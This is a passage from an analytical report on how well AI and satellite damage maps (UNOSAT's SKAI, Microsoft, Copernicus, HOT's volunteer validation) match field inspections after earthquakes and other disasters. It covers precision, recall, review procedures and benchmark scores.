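UNOSAT tested the system on nine disasters that its analysts had already mapped by hand: earthquakes in Syria and Morocco, floods in Rwanda and Bangladesh, a storm in Libya, a fire in Tunisia, cyclones in the Philippines and the Caribbean, and the 2022 eruption in Tonga. On average, the team could cover seven times the area and needed only a sixth of the time, less than a day, to reach what Bromley and colleagues call "directional findings". The term seems to mean a first idea of where the damage lies. The system probably saves less time on a map that an analyst has corrected building by building.

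Accuracy for individual buildings reached 0.75 or more, but only when the sample was large and well balanced between damaged and undamaged buildings. The reference was UNOSAT's own manual work, so the figure measures agreement with analysts, as most of Microsoft's figures do. Bromley and colleagues don't split it into precision and recall. If recall and specificity were both 75%, then in a town of 10,000 buildings with 500 damaged, the model would mark 375 damaged buildings and 2,375 sound ones as damaged, a precision of 14%. UNOSAT's refusal to publish without a correction is understandable if the real figures are anywhere near these.

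UNOSAT began using the system in live responses in late 2025. UN Global Pulse counts 11 activations in nine countries, covering earthquakes, floods, cyclones and complex emergencies. The largest it describes was for Hurricane Melissa, when the team processed 3,776 square kilometres of Jamaica and gave preliminary scores to more than 385,000 buildings. The UN Development Programme used the maps to estimate the volume and location of debris in days instead of weeks. The publisher's name matters because these analyses can influence governments, as when Jamaica's prime minister cited this one in a briefing to parliament.

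The team later compared the AI results for Melissa with manual maps and obtained r² values between 0.84 and 0.94. UN Global Pulse treats anything above 0.8 as good enough for operations. These values measure how closely the two sets of results agree on the density of damage across an area, not the share of buildings labelled correctly. A squared correlation also ignores differences of scale. If analysts count 10, 20 and 40 damaged buildings in three districts and the model finds 5, 10 and 20, r² is 1 even though the model missed half of the damaged buildings. A high value is good evidence that the model ranks districts correctly, which an agency needs to decide where to start clearance, but weaker evidence for an estimate of total debris tonnage. The comparison also allowed for SKAI mainly detecting severe damage and destruction, so it shows little about lighter damage.

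UN Global Pulse does not say how much of the Jamaican map people checked. One analyst spending five seconds on each of the 385,000 buildings would need about 535 hours, or 67 eight-hour days. Even a team of ten would need more than a working week, so a review done in a few days must focus on some buildings and skim the rest. The newest version of the software produces an initial assessment with no further training, and its list of steps now marks the earlier stage of human labelling as "optional".

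### Quality control at Copernicus

Copernicus has had rules for checking maps since its early days. *Copernicus-EMS Mapping Guidelines and best practice* (Broglia, Louvrier and Lemoine, 2013) tells the contractors who make the maps to inspect each one before delivery, preferably printed at full size. The JRC then reviews the products and sends back those with problems. Of the first 40 activations, 16 passed with their first version, 22 went to a second version and 2 to a third. Some new versions were made because users changed their requests, so the JRC sent back at most 24 of the 40 for faults. A later webinar presentation by Gambardella still lists quality assurance of the deliverables among the JRC's tasks.

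Even so, the 2013 guidelines don't make everyone wait for the JRC. A contractor may send out a "first available map" early if it has the words "Not yet quality reviewed by EC" in red at the foot. The contractor must also put the phrase "First available map" in the name of each data file and in the record of each feature. This is a sensible way to keep caveats from getting lost, because anyone who downloads the data gets a warning attached to every building. The finished map must include its estimated accuracy, how that was estimated, the main limitations of the images and the name of the person who did the quality control.

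Much of the document concerns legends, colours, symbols and file names. A map can meet all these requirements and still show the wrong damage grades for buildings. This service produced the nearly blank satellite map of Accumoli described earlier three years after the guidelines.

A separate Validation Service tests whether the content is right. Donezar-Hoyos, Albizua-Huarte and colleagues (2020), in *The Copernicus EMS Validation service as a vector*, explain that it works independently of the mapmakers, on a sample of products that the European Commission selects. Only authorised users and the mapping contractors receive the results, so a relief agency outside those groups must take the maps on trust. Some results are published, however. Ciriza Labiano, Donezar-Hoyos and colleagues (2021), in *Análisis de la evaluación de daños en edificios*, compared four building maps with a reference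 that relied heavily on field inspection.

Analysts can grade buildings using the four categories of IWG-SEM, the working group of satellite mappers. Its guidelines are meant to make different mapping bodies grade the same building in the same way, and they illustrate the categories with pictures of how the damage looks from a satellite, an aircraft and a drone. Analysts may split "damaged" into minor and major only if the image shows details as small as about 10 centimetres, which rules out satellite images. The "possibly damaged" category lets them judge a building by the rubble around it, so they may well miss some of the same isolated damage as software that relies on neighbouring buildings.

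The building guidelines set no minimum accuracy. *Emergency Mapping Guidelines*, the general rules from the working group IWG-SEM, has a section on qualification levels for mapping organizations, with a self-assessment.

Copernicus does have a numerical requirement for another kind of map. Copernicus EMS's *EMSN159* (2023), a technical report on the wildfire in Rhodes, gives a required accuracy of 85% for the burnt-area map. The product belongs to the slower service for recovery planning, which allows five to ten days for delivery. The mapmakers test it themselves, on a sample of 300 from a layer with two classes, burnt and unburnt. They chose this number because a textbook recommends 298 for an accuracy of 90%, and they considered 300 to be on the safe side for 85%. In fact the lower target needs the larger sample. The margin of error depends on accuracy × (1 − accuracy), which is 0.09 at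 90% and about 0.13 at 85%, so the same margin would take about 420. With 300, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.04

A map that scores exactly 85% could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 81% to 89%. This is good enough for a burnt area, but an 85% minimum would work poorly for buildings, because a map showing no damage would pass in any town where fewer than 15% of buildings are damaged. A useful requirement for building maps would set separate minimums for precision and recall, and the sample would have to include enough damaged buildings to test recall.

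### The volunteer vote in Venezuela

Trained analysts are scarce, and after the earthquakes of 24 June 2026 in Venezuela, the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team (HOT) tried using a large number of volunteers instead. HOT had damage estimates from several AI sources and asked the volunteers to help determine which ones to believe. They worked on MapSwipe, an app that shows people small pieces of satellite imagery and records their answers. According to HOT's slides, *Role of GeoAI in Damage Assessment for Disaster Response*, 600 volunteers took part in four days.

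The rules are in *Validated damage areas*, the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team (HOT) page that accompanies the data. HOT divided the affected towns into hexagonal cells roughly 50 metres across, so a cell could contain several buildings. Volunteers saw only cells in which HOT's model (fAIr) or Microsoft's had detected damage. HOT left out a third source, based on radar, because people can't easily confirm a change in a radar echo by looking at a picture. Several volunteers marked each cell either "damaged" or "not sure". The cell was labelled "accepted" if more than half chose "damaged", and "uncertain" otherwise, including ties.

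Volunteers could not answer "undamaged", so one who saw a row of intact roofs had to give the same answer as one who saw only shadow. "Uncertain" therefore covers intact buildings, poor images and damage that most volunteers overlooked, and an agency that reads it as "safe" will make mistakes. Nobody can work out the two models' precision from the votes either, because volunteers had no way to mark a false alarm. HOT kept the vote counts for each cell in the data file, so an agency that worries more about missing damage than about wasted journeys can set its own threshold, say at 30%.

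Does a majority vote improve on one person's judgement? It depends on how visible the damage is. If five volunteers vote independently and each recognises the damage with probability *p*, the chance that at least three do so is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

A majority vote of five volunteers has an 84% chance of confirming a collapse that 70% of volunteers would notice, but only a 32% chance of confirming a damaged wall that 40% would notice. With 15 volunteers, the chance for the wall falls to 21%. Adding volunteers therefore makes the vote more reliable for obvious damage and less likely to confirm subtle damage. Voting also reduces false reports. If each volunteer wrongly sees damage in 20% of intact cells, a vote of five wrongly marks only 6% of intact cells as damaged. But the volunteers all look at the same picture, and a shadow that resembles a hole in a roof may fool most of them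 at once, so these figures may be too favourable.

HOT's slides include the lessons that several people can agree on a wrong answer, that split votes are hard to interpret, and that organisations should publish such results only with caveats. HOT adds that remote checking gives the full picture only when combined with field data.

Those caveats are hard to find once the map has been passed on. *Earthquake in Venezuela* (2026), the International Charter Space and Major Disasters' page for the disaster, offers a product called "AI generated, Human validated building damages" and lists a member of HOT among the contributors. If this is the MapSwipe layer, as seems likely, "human validated" means that most of a small group of volunteers agreed with a model. At UNOSAT the same words would mean that a professional analyst had corrected the map. An agency needs to know which kind of check was done,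 especially if it trusts the map because of who published it.

### What a check of flagged buildings leaves out

MapSwipe volunteers could reject a model's false alarms but could not report damage that both models had missed, because nobody showed them those cells. Any review that starts from the buildings a model has marked has the same limit. The earlier example shows how much this matters. In that town, 500 of the 10,000 buildings are damaged, and the model has a recall of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Suppose that the reviewers recognise 90% of damaged buildings and 98% of sound ones, and that their mistakes are independent of the model's.

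| Buildings reviewed | Number reviewed | False alarms left | Missed damage | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 950 | 100 | 30% | 80% |
| Marked only | 1,350 | 19 | 140 | 95% | 72% |
| Marked and borderline | 2,350 | 37 | 68 | 92% | 86% |
| All | 10,000 | 190 | 50 | 70% | 90% |

Reviewing only the marked buildings raises precision from 30% to 95%, so a team that has to drive to each address makes far fewer wasted trips. Recall falls from 80% to 72% because the reviewers wrongly reject 40 damaged buildings. Even perfect reviewers couldn't raise it above 80%, since they can't add buildings the map missed. The reviewed map shows 379 damaged buildings when there are 500, and a reader who sees the word "validated" has no reason to suspect that the total is too low.

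Reviewing every building finds the most damage, but it takes more than seven times as much work as reviewing only the marked ones, which uses up most of the time the model was meant to save. It also brings back false alarms on 2% of the 9,500 sound buildings, or 190. The compromise in the third row adds the 1,000 unmarked buildings with borderline scores, which in this example include 80 of the 100 damaged buildings the model missed. This recovers much of the lost recall with a quarter of the work of reviewing everything. Like the stratified check in the previous section, it works only if most of the missed damage has borderline scores.

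People and models probably miss many of the same buildings, because both depend on what is visible from above. If so, reviewers would wrongly reject fewer of the marked buildings and a full review would find fewer of the unmarked ones, so the recall figures in the table would all move closer to 80%.

UNOSAT's procedure is better in principle than the one in the second row, because its analysts can correct both kinds of error. But they can't look everywhere in a large disaster, and they use the heatmap to choose where to look. A district that the first pass scores as intact is likely to get the least attention.

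### How far trained people agree

The figures of 90% and 98% are assumptions, but Manzini and colleagues offer some evidence on how consistent people are. To compare satellite and drone labels for 15,814 buildings after Hurricanes Harvey, Michael and Ian, they used existing drone labels and had 83 annotators label 33,434 satellite views of the buildings on the xBD scale. Other people then checked the annotators' work in stages.

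In the first stage, a single reviewer looked at each image tile and rejected or edited 41.3% of them. A tile held about three labels and counted as edited if any of them changed, so the share of wrong labels was probably lower. A committee of at least two of the researchers then checked every label on the tiles the reviewer had approved, and changed 23.9%. The committee could see all the satellite views of a building together, which the first reviewer could not, and this must explain some of the changes. A last inspection changed another 0.8%. The labels therefore needed a second review before they were stable, and the people doing it had no deadline. In an emergency, the map would probably have been published after the first review.

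Practice and written rules help, but some subjectivity remains. Ciriza Labiano and colleagues asked experienced analysts to agree on criteria and collect examples of each grade before starting, yet still judged the middle grades to be partly subjective. Cioppa and colleagues describe similar subjectivity in hand-made labels generally, and attribute it to overlapping categories, nearby debris and misaligned images.

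Reviewers can also agree and be wrong. Even after review, the satellite and drone labels in the hurricane study differed for at least 29% of buildings, and for 32% when the researchers used the satellite view closest in time to the drone flight. The satellite labels usually showed less damage. Among buildings with major damage in the drone images, more than twice as many got a lower satellite label as got the same one. The two sources gave nearly the same count of destroyed buildings. Manzini and colleagues had no ground inspections, so they can't say which labels were correct, but the drone images were about ten times sharper and probably closer to the truth. Careful reviewers of satellite images therefore seem dependable at identifying destroyed buildings, but much less so at assessing a house with part of its roof gone. Adding reviewers would not change this, because the satellite images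 lack the detail they need.

These people also didn't have a model's answer in front of them. Analysts who correct SKAI's output do see one, and the MapSwipe volunteers in effect did too, since they saw only cells that a model had flagged. People who check a machine's work may accept answers they would not have given on their own, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. If analysts at UNOSAT defer in this way, the corrected map will contain more of the model's errors than the table above suggests. Neither the nine-disaster test nor the hurricane study measured this bias.

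It would not be hard to measure how well people catch the models' errors. UNOSAT could give two groups of analysts the same district, one with SKAI's output and one without, and compare what each group misses. HOT could mix some unflagged cells into its next campaign, without telling the volunteers which they are, and add a button for "undamaged". That would show how often people find damage where no model flagged any and how often they reject a false alarm, and it would give a first estimate of the damage that both models had missed. Cioppa and colleagues raise the related possibility that future competitions could score the whole service, including a limited amount of timed manual correction, instead of the software alone.

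## The case for letting field inspection settle individual buildings

Earthquakes cause a lot of damage that satellite images don't show, and having more people check the images won't reveal it. Many engineers therefore accept damage maps for deciding where inspectors go first, but not for deciding whether a particular building is safe. To decide that, someone has to look at the building in person and preferably go inside.

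After an earthquake in Turkey, the environment ministry's teams grade each building, and the grade helps determine whether people can go home or need temporary housing. *An Evaluation on Damage Assessment Works in Kahramanmaraş Earthquake* (Aydoğdu Gürbüz and Aslan, 2023) sets out the grades, which depend largely on crack width. Cracks of 5 to 10 millimetres in a load-bearing wall mean moderate damage, and extensive shear cracks wider than 10 millimetres mean severe damage. A pixel in the sharpest commercial satellite images is about 300 millimetres wide, and those images barely show the walls where the cracks appear.

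Software can't easily learn to recognise this damage from existing training data either. Manzini and colleagues found eleven collections of overhead images made for training damage models, all labelled by people working from the images alone. Those people would label a building with a shattered ground floor under a sound roof "no damage", and a model trained on their labels learns to do the same.

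### What an overhead image hides

Analysts can easily miss a ground-floor collapse in images taken from above. An apartment block with shops on the ground floor has wide openings and few walls there, which makes that floor weaker and more flexible than those above it. Engineers call this a soft storey. In an earthquake, most of the sideways movement concentrates in the soft storey, its columns fail, and the rest of the block drops in one piece. From above, the roof has the same outline but is about three metres lower. The block's shadow is shorter, but that is easy to overlook, especially if the earlier image dates from another season.

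Several floors can also collapse onto one another and leave the roof slab nearly whole on top. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that their maps don't count damage under an intact roof.

Other buildings stay standing but lose parts of their walls. Microsoft's automated map rated one such building in Antakya as 0% damaged, while the British field team, EEFIT, graded it "very heavy damage". Voelker and colleagues print a photograph of its broken side next to a satellite image in which the roof looks whole. The satellite took its image on 8 February 2023 and the team visited in mid-March, so aftershocks may have added some of the damage. But the side would have been just as hard to see from above on either date.

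Software may also assign visible rubble to the wrong place. When a building topples sideways or its walls fall outwards, much of the debris lands in the street. A program that counts damaged pixels only inside the footprint gives the building too low a damage score. The margins that HASTE now adds around each footprint should catch some of these cases, but in a dense street they can also include rubble from neighbouring buildings.

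Damage can also be too small and scattered to show up in satellite images. *The Potential of Copernicus Satellites for Disaster Response* (2025) tested a model on free images with a resolution of 10 metres. The model scored well on fires, floods and tsunamis, which change large continuous areas. But when an earthquake in Mexico hit small, widely separated buildings, the model detected none of the damage, and people couldn't see it in the images either.

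Measuring height could solve some of these problems. *Post-Earthquake Damage Mapping via Remote Sensing* (Taşkın, Musaoğlu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Hong and colleagues applied to 800 square kilometres around Kahramanmaraş. The method builds a surface model, accurate to within a metre, from laser measurements and pairs of satellite images taken from different angles. It then compares the heights inside each building's footprint before and after the earthquake to estimate how many floors have collapsed. It processed 48,092 buildings within an hour and found 2,709 that had collapsed.

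With an error of about one metre, this method could detect a missing three-metre storey, and so find a soft-storey collapse that a normal damage map misses. Hong and colleagues checked 361 buildings against Google Street View and report that the floor estimates were 93% accurate. That figure would be much less impressive if most of those buildings were still standing, because the collapsed ones are the hard ones to find. Voelker and colleagues had less success with heights estimated from single radar images. Their method never gave a building more than a 14% probability of collapse, and many destroyed buildings scored low. Height measurements also can't reveal a cracked column in a building that hasn't moved.

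### The British team's comparison

EEFIT used damage maps to help choose where to inspect, as supporters of field inspection recommend. Its remote-sensing group looked for districts with mixed damage by calculating how much the damage varied within each one, then recommended eleven areas to visit. Broken roads and a short schedule kept the 15-member field team from reaching them all, and it worked in four cities between 13 and 17 March 2023. The remote-sensing group then compared the maps with each other and with two sets of ground inspections.

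For the Copernicus map, analysts graded 49,116 points in 20 cities by eye, each representing a building or a city block. Microsoft's map gave the percentage of each building footprint that was damaged, based on optical images taken between 7 and 9 February. The coarse radar map with 30-metre pixels came from ARIA, a team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the California Institute of Technology. The EEFIT group made the other coarse radar map itself, using data from an Argentinian satellite. The ground data came from the Turkish ministry, which had released grades for about 1.3 million buildings, and from EEFIT's own survey.

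To compare two datasets, the group looked up the values each gave for the same location. If both datasets consisted of points, it paired each point with the nearest one in the other dataset and discarded pairs more than 10 metres apart. It then calculated correlation coefficients, which are 1 when two sets of values rise together in a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

| Datasets compared | What each is based on | Correlation |
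|---|---|---|
| Copernicus and the ministry | Optical images read by analysts; field inspection | 0.65 |
| Microsoft and Copernicus | Optical images read by a model; optical images read by analysts | 0.62 |
| ARIA and Copernicus | Radar; optical images read by analysts | 0.31 |
| Microsoft and the ministry | Optical images read by a model; field inspection | 0.29 |
| ARIA and the ministry | Radar; field inspection | 0.28 |
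| All other pairs | Various | Under 0.2 |

Microsoft's map agreed much better with the Copernicus map than with the ministry's inspections. Based on the squared correlation coefficients, Microsoft's percentages account for about 38% of the variation in the Copernicus grades but only 8% of the variation in the ministry's. The two pairs of datasets cover different buildings, so these figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, when two maps agree, an agency should ask whether both come from the same kind of image, since they may be missing the same damage.

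The top row of the table is more favorable to satellite maps, because analysts reading images under pressure gave grades that agreed fairly well with the ministry's. But Voelker and colleagues found that even in the best pairs, the middle grades overlapped so much that the trend was uncertain. Most of the agreement probably comes from the lowest and highest grades.

Automatic matching can pair the wrong buildings, so the group also identified 206 buildings by hand. They compared field photographs and Google Street View with satellite images, using roofs, windows, the shape of the building and nearby objects such as trees and flagpoles. Only the Microsoft map, the ARIA map and the ministry's data overlapped well with these buildings. The group rescaled every damage value to run from 0 to 1 and measured how far apart two datasets were by the Euclidean distance:

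distance = √(sum over all buildings of (first value − second value)²)

The two field surveys were closest, at 2.6, and the Microsoft and ARIA maps were furthest apart, at 6.0. Dividing these numbers by √206 gives the typical difference per building. This is 0.18 for the field surveys, just under one grade on EEFIT's scale of 0 to 5, and 0.42 for the two maps, or about two grades. Two inspectors who differ by one grade may disagree about repairs, but a difference of two grades can separate a building with moderate damage from one with very heavy damage.

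### How a map can be 96% accurate and miss half the collapses

The Copernicus map's two scores against the ministry's data, 96.1% agreement and 50.3% of collapses missed, can both be true because most buildings were standing. The total error is made up of missed collapses and false alarms:

3.9% = 50.3% × share collapsed + false alarms as a share of all buildings

The number of false alarms can't be negative, so at most 3.9 ÷ 50.3, or about 7.8%, of the compared buildings had collapsed. The two published figures don't narrow that share further, and the map's quality depends heavily on it. For 10,000 buildings, the possibilities include the following.

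| Share collapsed | Collapses found | Collapses missed | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy of a blank map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99 | 101 | 289 | 26% | 98% |
| 5% | 248 | 252 | 138 | 64% | 95% |
| 7.5% | 373 | 377 | 13 | 97% | 92.5% |

The Copernicus map's accuracy is 96.1% in every row. A map that marked no buildings as collapsed would have scored higher if fewer than 3.9% of the buildings had collapsed.

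EEFIT's own survey agreed with the ministry on 76.5% of buildings, but comparing this with the satellite map's higher percentage doesn't show which is more reliable. The EEFIT team had chosen places with mixed damage, where far fewer buildings were easy to agree on.

Part of the 50.3% comes from differing definitions. According to Aydoğdu Gürbüz and Aslan, the ministry's "collapsed" grade includes partial collapse of the load-bearing system or the roof. Copernicus grades a building with a partly collapsed roof as "damaged" and reserves "destroyed" for worse cases. Because the comparison counted only the top grade, a building that Copernicus analysts had correctly marked as "damaged" could count as a missed collapse. A rescue team that visited every building marked "damaged" or "destroyed" would probably have missed fewer than half of the collapsed buildings, though nobody has published that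 figure.

Voelker and colleagues add several warnings about the official data. The ministry updated its grades for about a month, partly because of new inspections and presumably also because residents objected. The version in the comparison dates from 20 February and may have been preliminary. It contained few moderately damaged buildings, apparently because the ministry's procedure pushes grades towards the two ends of the scale, so the group left that class out. This matters less for the collapse figures, which depend only on the top grade. Buildings could also have fallen or been demolished after the satellites took their images.

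The miss rate of a radar model that the group tested depended heavily on the reference data. The model, which classifies individual buildings as collapsed or standing, missed 3.7% of collapsed buildings when measured against the Copernicus map and 23.0% when measured against the ministry's data. Its training labels had come partly from Copernicus, so it had learned to find the collapses that analysts could see. It still missed a smaller share of the collapses the ministry recorded than the Copernicus analysts had. But its overall accuracy against the ministry's data was only 58.7%, so it must have marked many standing buildings as collapsed.

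### Hospitals, dialysis centres and pharmacies

A citywide average may not show how accurately a map assesses the buildings that matter most to relief agencies. Ramachandran, Yadav and Schroeder (2025), in *Implementation of remote-sensing models to identify post-disaster health facility damage*, tested the Microsoft map and one made with Google's SKAI on health facilities in Antakya, Kahramanmaraş and İskenderun. They found locations for 25 hospitals, 13 dialysis centres and 454 pharmacies. They counted a facility as damaged on the Microsoft map if more than 40% of its footprint was marked as damaged, and on the Google map if the model classed it as "major damage" or "destroyed".

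For the 38 hospitals and dialysis centres, the Microsoft and Google maps both had a recall of 43%. Specificity was 94% for Microsoft's map and 97% for Google's. The pharmacies had no reference because they are privately owned and nobody had collected reliable data on them.

These percentages come from only 38 facilities, of which seven had damage. Each map found three of the seven. The 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 10% to 82%, which is consistent with either a poor map or a fairly good one. Readers can work out the counts for each type of facility from the published percentages.

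| | Hospitals | Dialysis centres |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities | 25 | 13 |
| Source of the reference | Two people reading satellite images | Turkish Nephrological Institute |
| Damaged, by that reference | 3 | 4 |
| Found by Microsoft | 3 | 0 |
| Found by Google | 2 | 1 |

Microsoft's map found all three damaged hospitals, but people had identified those hospitals from satellite images. It found none of the four damaged dialysis centres, which a source in the country had identified. Damage hidden from satellites would produce this pattern. Ramachandran and colleagues suggest instead that hospitals are easier to assess because they are larger and stand apart from other buildings. With so few buildings, the data can't distinguish between the two explanations. Even a map that finds 60% of damaged dialysis centres would miss all four about once in 40 tries.

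The two maps often disagreed about which facilities had damage. Microsoft's marked 51 of the 492 and Google's marked 21. Ramachandran and colleagues measured the agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two maps showing mostly undamaged buildings will often agree by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Two maps that marked 51 and 21 facilities at random would agree on about 86% of them. The actual kappa was 0.32, which corresponds to agreement on about 91%. These figures imply that both maps marked the same 13 facilities, while Microsoft's marked another 38 and Google's another 8. An agency that inspected every facility marked on either map would have visited 59, fewer than a quarter of which were marked on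 both. Kappa was highest in Antakya, the worst-hit of the three cities, at 0.36, and only 0.05 in İskenderun.

Two members of the study team examined images of 50 facilities to look for causes. In 13 cases, Microsoft's footprint had merged several small buildings into one. If one of four equal houses in a merged footprint collapses, the damaged fraction is about 25%, below the 40% cut-off, so the map shows all four as undamaged. Damage classification was wrong in 11 cases. In six of those, at least one of the models had failed to mark a building that had collapsed completely.

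This last error is surprising, since total collapse should be the easiest damage to see. Robinson and colleagues take the low recall as a sign of the footprint problem described above, in which rubble lies outside the outline. This explanation fits the six collapsed buildings but doesn't explain the merged footprints. It also suggests that better software could find some of the missed damage, though it couldn't find damage under an intact roof.

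When Robinson, Gupta and colleagues (2023) estimated in the lab's *Turkey Earthquake Report* that the earthquakes had damaged or destroyed 3,849 buildings in four cities, they limited the claim to damage "visible from satellite imagery". A reader who ignores that limit would mistake the estimate for a count of all the damage.

### Recovering missed damage by counting whole areas

A map that is unreliable for single buildings may still show which neighbourhoods are most damaged. Ramachandran and colleagues divided the cities into hexagons of 0.125 square kilometres, each about 380 metres across, and calculated what share of the buildings in each hexagon the maps marked as damaged. They then treated every facility in the top quarter of hexagons as probably damaged, whatever the maps showed for the facility itself.

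| | Microsoft, single buildings | Microsoft, hexagons | Google, single buildings | Google, hexagons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 43% | 71% | 43% | 57% |
| Specificity | 94% | 87% | 97% | 84% |
| Damaged facilities found, of 7 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| False alarms, of 31 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Agreement between the two maps rose slightly, from a kappa of 0.32 to 0.38. Microsoft's map found two more damaged facilities but also produced two more false alarms, a good trade for an agency deciding where to send inspectors. Google's map found one more damaged facility and produced four more false alarms.

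Some of the improvement comes from marking more facilities. With hexagons, Microsoft's map marked nine of the 38 instead of five. But marking nine at random would have found fewer than two of the seven damaged facilities on average, so the neighbourhood does help to identify damaged facilities. The cut-off is still a weak point. The method always marks the top quarter of neighbourhoods, even in a city with hardly any damage, and leaves the other three quarters unmarked even if most of the city's neighbourhoods are in ruins.

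Aggregation works because errors that are spread evenly don't change the ranking of areas much. If a map has the same recall and specificity everywhere, the share of buildings it marks in an area is

share marked = recall × share damaged + (1 − specificity) × (1 − share damaged)

With Microsoft's recall of 43% and specificity of 94%, the share of buildings the map would mark as damaged is about 6% plus 0.37 times the share actually damaged. It would mark about 10% of buildings in an area where 10% are damaged, and 25% where half are. The map badly understates the damage in the harder-hit area but still ranks that area above the other.

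The difference is harder to detect in small areas. Microsoft's map had an average of 36 buildings per hexagon, so it would mark between three and four as damaged in the lightly damaged area and about nine in the other. If the errors are independent, it would rank the two areas correctly about 97% of the time, but only about 70% of the time if they had 10% and 20% damage. A relief coordinator can trust such a map to separate a devastated neighbourhood from a mostly sound one, but not to choose between two that look similar.

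Hidden damage is harder to deal with because it is not spread evenly. Soft-storey failures happen in one kind of building, which may make up whole districts. Suppose that half the buildings in a district of apartment blocks have collapsed ground floors and the map detects only 20% of them. It would mark about 13% of the district's buildings, the same share as in a district of small houses where 20% are damaged and the map detects 43% of those. Inspectors who followed the map would treat the two districts alike. Larger hexagons wouldn't help. The map's users would need to know which types of building each district contains and, ideally, the map's recall for each type.

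### Errors and delays in field surveys

The usual objection to field inspection is that it takes too long. CrisisReady (2025), the research group behind the health facility study, describes ground assessments as accurate but slow, often taking weeks, with small facilities assessed last. Andrew Schroeder, one of the study's three researchers and head of research at Direct Relief, told that organization he hopes for a full assessment of a region's health system within 42 to 78 hours, "without having to put assessors on the ground", if the errors found in the study can be controlled. The study concluded that the maps aren't sensitive enough to replace ground evaluations.

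Türkiye's 2023 inspection shows how fast field inspection can go when a state commits fully to it. Aydoğdu Gürbüz and Aslan report that about 8,000 technical staff did the work in 45 days, followed by 20 days for objections, though elsewhere in the article they say the work took about a month. The teams examined 2,329,780 buildings, or roughly six or seven per person per day. Few countries could find 8,000 people with the right training, and even this inspection finished much too late to guide the search for survivors.

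It also sent many inspectors to areas that the earthquakes hadn't affected. A disaster declaration covers the whole province, so teams visited every building in it. Aydoğdu Gürbüz and Aslan call this a serious waste of resources. They also warn that residents may take the visit as proof that their building will survive the next earthquake, although the inspectors only looked for damage from the last one.

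Inspectors also make mistakes, as they did after the 1999 earthquakes in north-western Türkiye. About 1,200 staff, working in teams of two, graded 334,000 homes and workplaces in 20 days, or about 28 per team per day. Owners objected to about a third of the reports in three provinces, according to an audit that Aydoğdu Gürbüz and Aslan cite, and the authorities accepted 86% of the objections in Kocaeli, 50% in Sakarya and 42% in Yalova. If owners objected at the same rate in each province, inspectors had to change about 29% of all reports in Kocaeli, 17% in Sakarya and 14% in Yalova.

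The true error rates could be higher, because owners whose grades entitled them to too much compensation had no reason to complain. They could also be lower, because another large earthquake struck on 12 November 1999, during the objection period, and some of the changed grades may reflect new damage. Aydoğdu Gürbüz and Aslan still conclude that many first assessments were wrong, and they blame inexperienced and poorly trained staff and a lack of proper criteria and forms.

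Better forms and training did not end the problem. Demir (2025), in *Post-earthquake structural damage assessment, lessons learned, and addressing objections following the 2023 Kahramanmaraş earthquakes*, found that objections in 2023 led to significant changes for buildings graded as moderately or severely damaged. Demir recommends inspecting in two stages and considering the type and cause of a crack. Some buildings are also too dangerous to enter, so the ministry's inspectors have to grade them from the outside, where they too can miss internal damage.

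These errors are a reason not to treat every field survey as the truth when measuring a map's recall, more than a reason to doubt field inspection itself. Taşkın and colleagues list human error and regional inconsistency in field labels among the main problems for AI damage assessment as a whole, because the errors affect both the training and the evaluation of models. If inspectors wrongly list some sound buildings as damaged, the measured recall of a map that correctly leaves them unmarked will be too low.

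But field errors don't make the map more reliable for a single building. Polat, Ağın Gözükızıl and Tezcan (2026), in *Recommendations for Improving Earthquake Damage Assessment Methods*, reviewed 62,983 appealed cases from the 2023 earthquakes and selected buildings with adequate photographs. They showed the photographs to architects and engineers experienced in damage assessment, who concluded that photographs alone were not enough and that visits were critical. If experts can't settle a disputed grade from photographs of the building, they are unlikely to settle it from an image of its roof. An owner who disagrees with an inspector can also ask for a second visit, which can uncover something the first one missed, while rerunning the model on the same image adds no new evidence.

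### Using a map to set the order of visits

Supporters of field inspection and supporters of fast maps could agree to use the map to set the order of visits, but not to exempt any building from inspection. In a town of 10,000 buildings, 500 of them damaged, a map with the recall and specificity of Microsoft's in the health facility study would mark 785 buildings as damaged. Inspectors who visited those first would find 215 damaged buildings, compared with about 39 in the same number of random visits.

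If they stopped there, they would leave 285 damaged buildings among the 9,215 unmarked ones, or about one in 32. A family from one of those damaged buildings might take the absence of a mark as permission to go home.

Visiting everyone would find the rest but would repeat the waste of 2023. A better approach is to inspect a random sample of buildings in districts that the map shows as intact. Suppose that inspectors visit 100 randomly chosen buildings in a large district of this kind and find no damage. If 3% or more of the buildings there had damage, this result would occur less than 5% of the time. The ministry could then send its teams elsewhere first and inspect the district's remaining buildings when owners ask. If the sample does turn up damage, the ministry can move the district up its inspection list, and the inspectors will have evidence about the map's recall that they could not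 have obtained from the image alone.

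## Whether accuracy on past disasters carries over to a new one

Tests on disasters that were new to the software show that a method's accuracy in past disasters is a poor guide to its accuracy in a new one. But until somebody has checked a new damage map, an agency can judge it only by the method's past accuracy. All three approaches depend on that record to some extent. Mappers who publish within hours use it to choose their software, UNOSAT's analysts rely on it when a heatmap guides where they look, and a ministry relies on it when it sends inspectors to the marked buildings first.

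### xBD and the xView2 contest

For most damage models, the record is a score on xBD, which covers 19 disasters from 2011 to 2019 and more than 850,000 labelled buildings. The US Defense Innovation Unit organised a contest around it, called xView2. Entrants had to find the buildings and grade the damage, and the organisers calculated

score = 0.3 × F1 for finding buildings + 0.7 × F1 for grading damage

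The second F1 is the harmonic mean of the F1 scores for the four grades, so failing on one grade pulls down the whole result. *Geographic Bias Analysis and Cross-Domain Generalization in Deep Learning-Based Building Damage Assessment* (Kshirsagar, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) lists the winner's scores as 0.91 for undamaged buildings, 0.64 for minor damage, 0.78 for major damage, 0.85 for destroyed buildings and 0.86 for finding buildings. The contest's formula combines these into an overall score of about 0.81. The best later result that Cioppa and colleagues cite is 0.82, so progress on this test has almost stopped.

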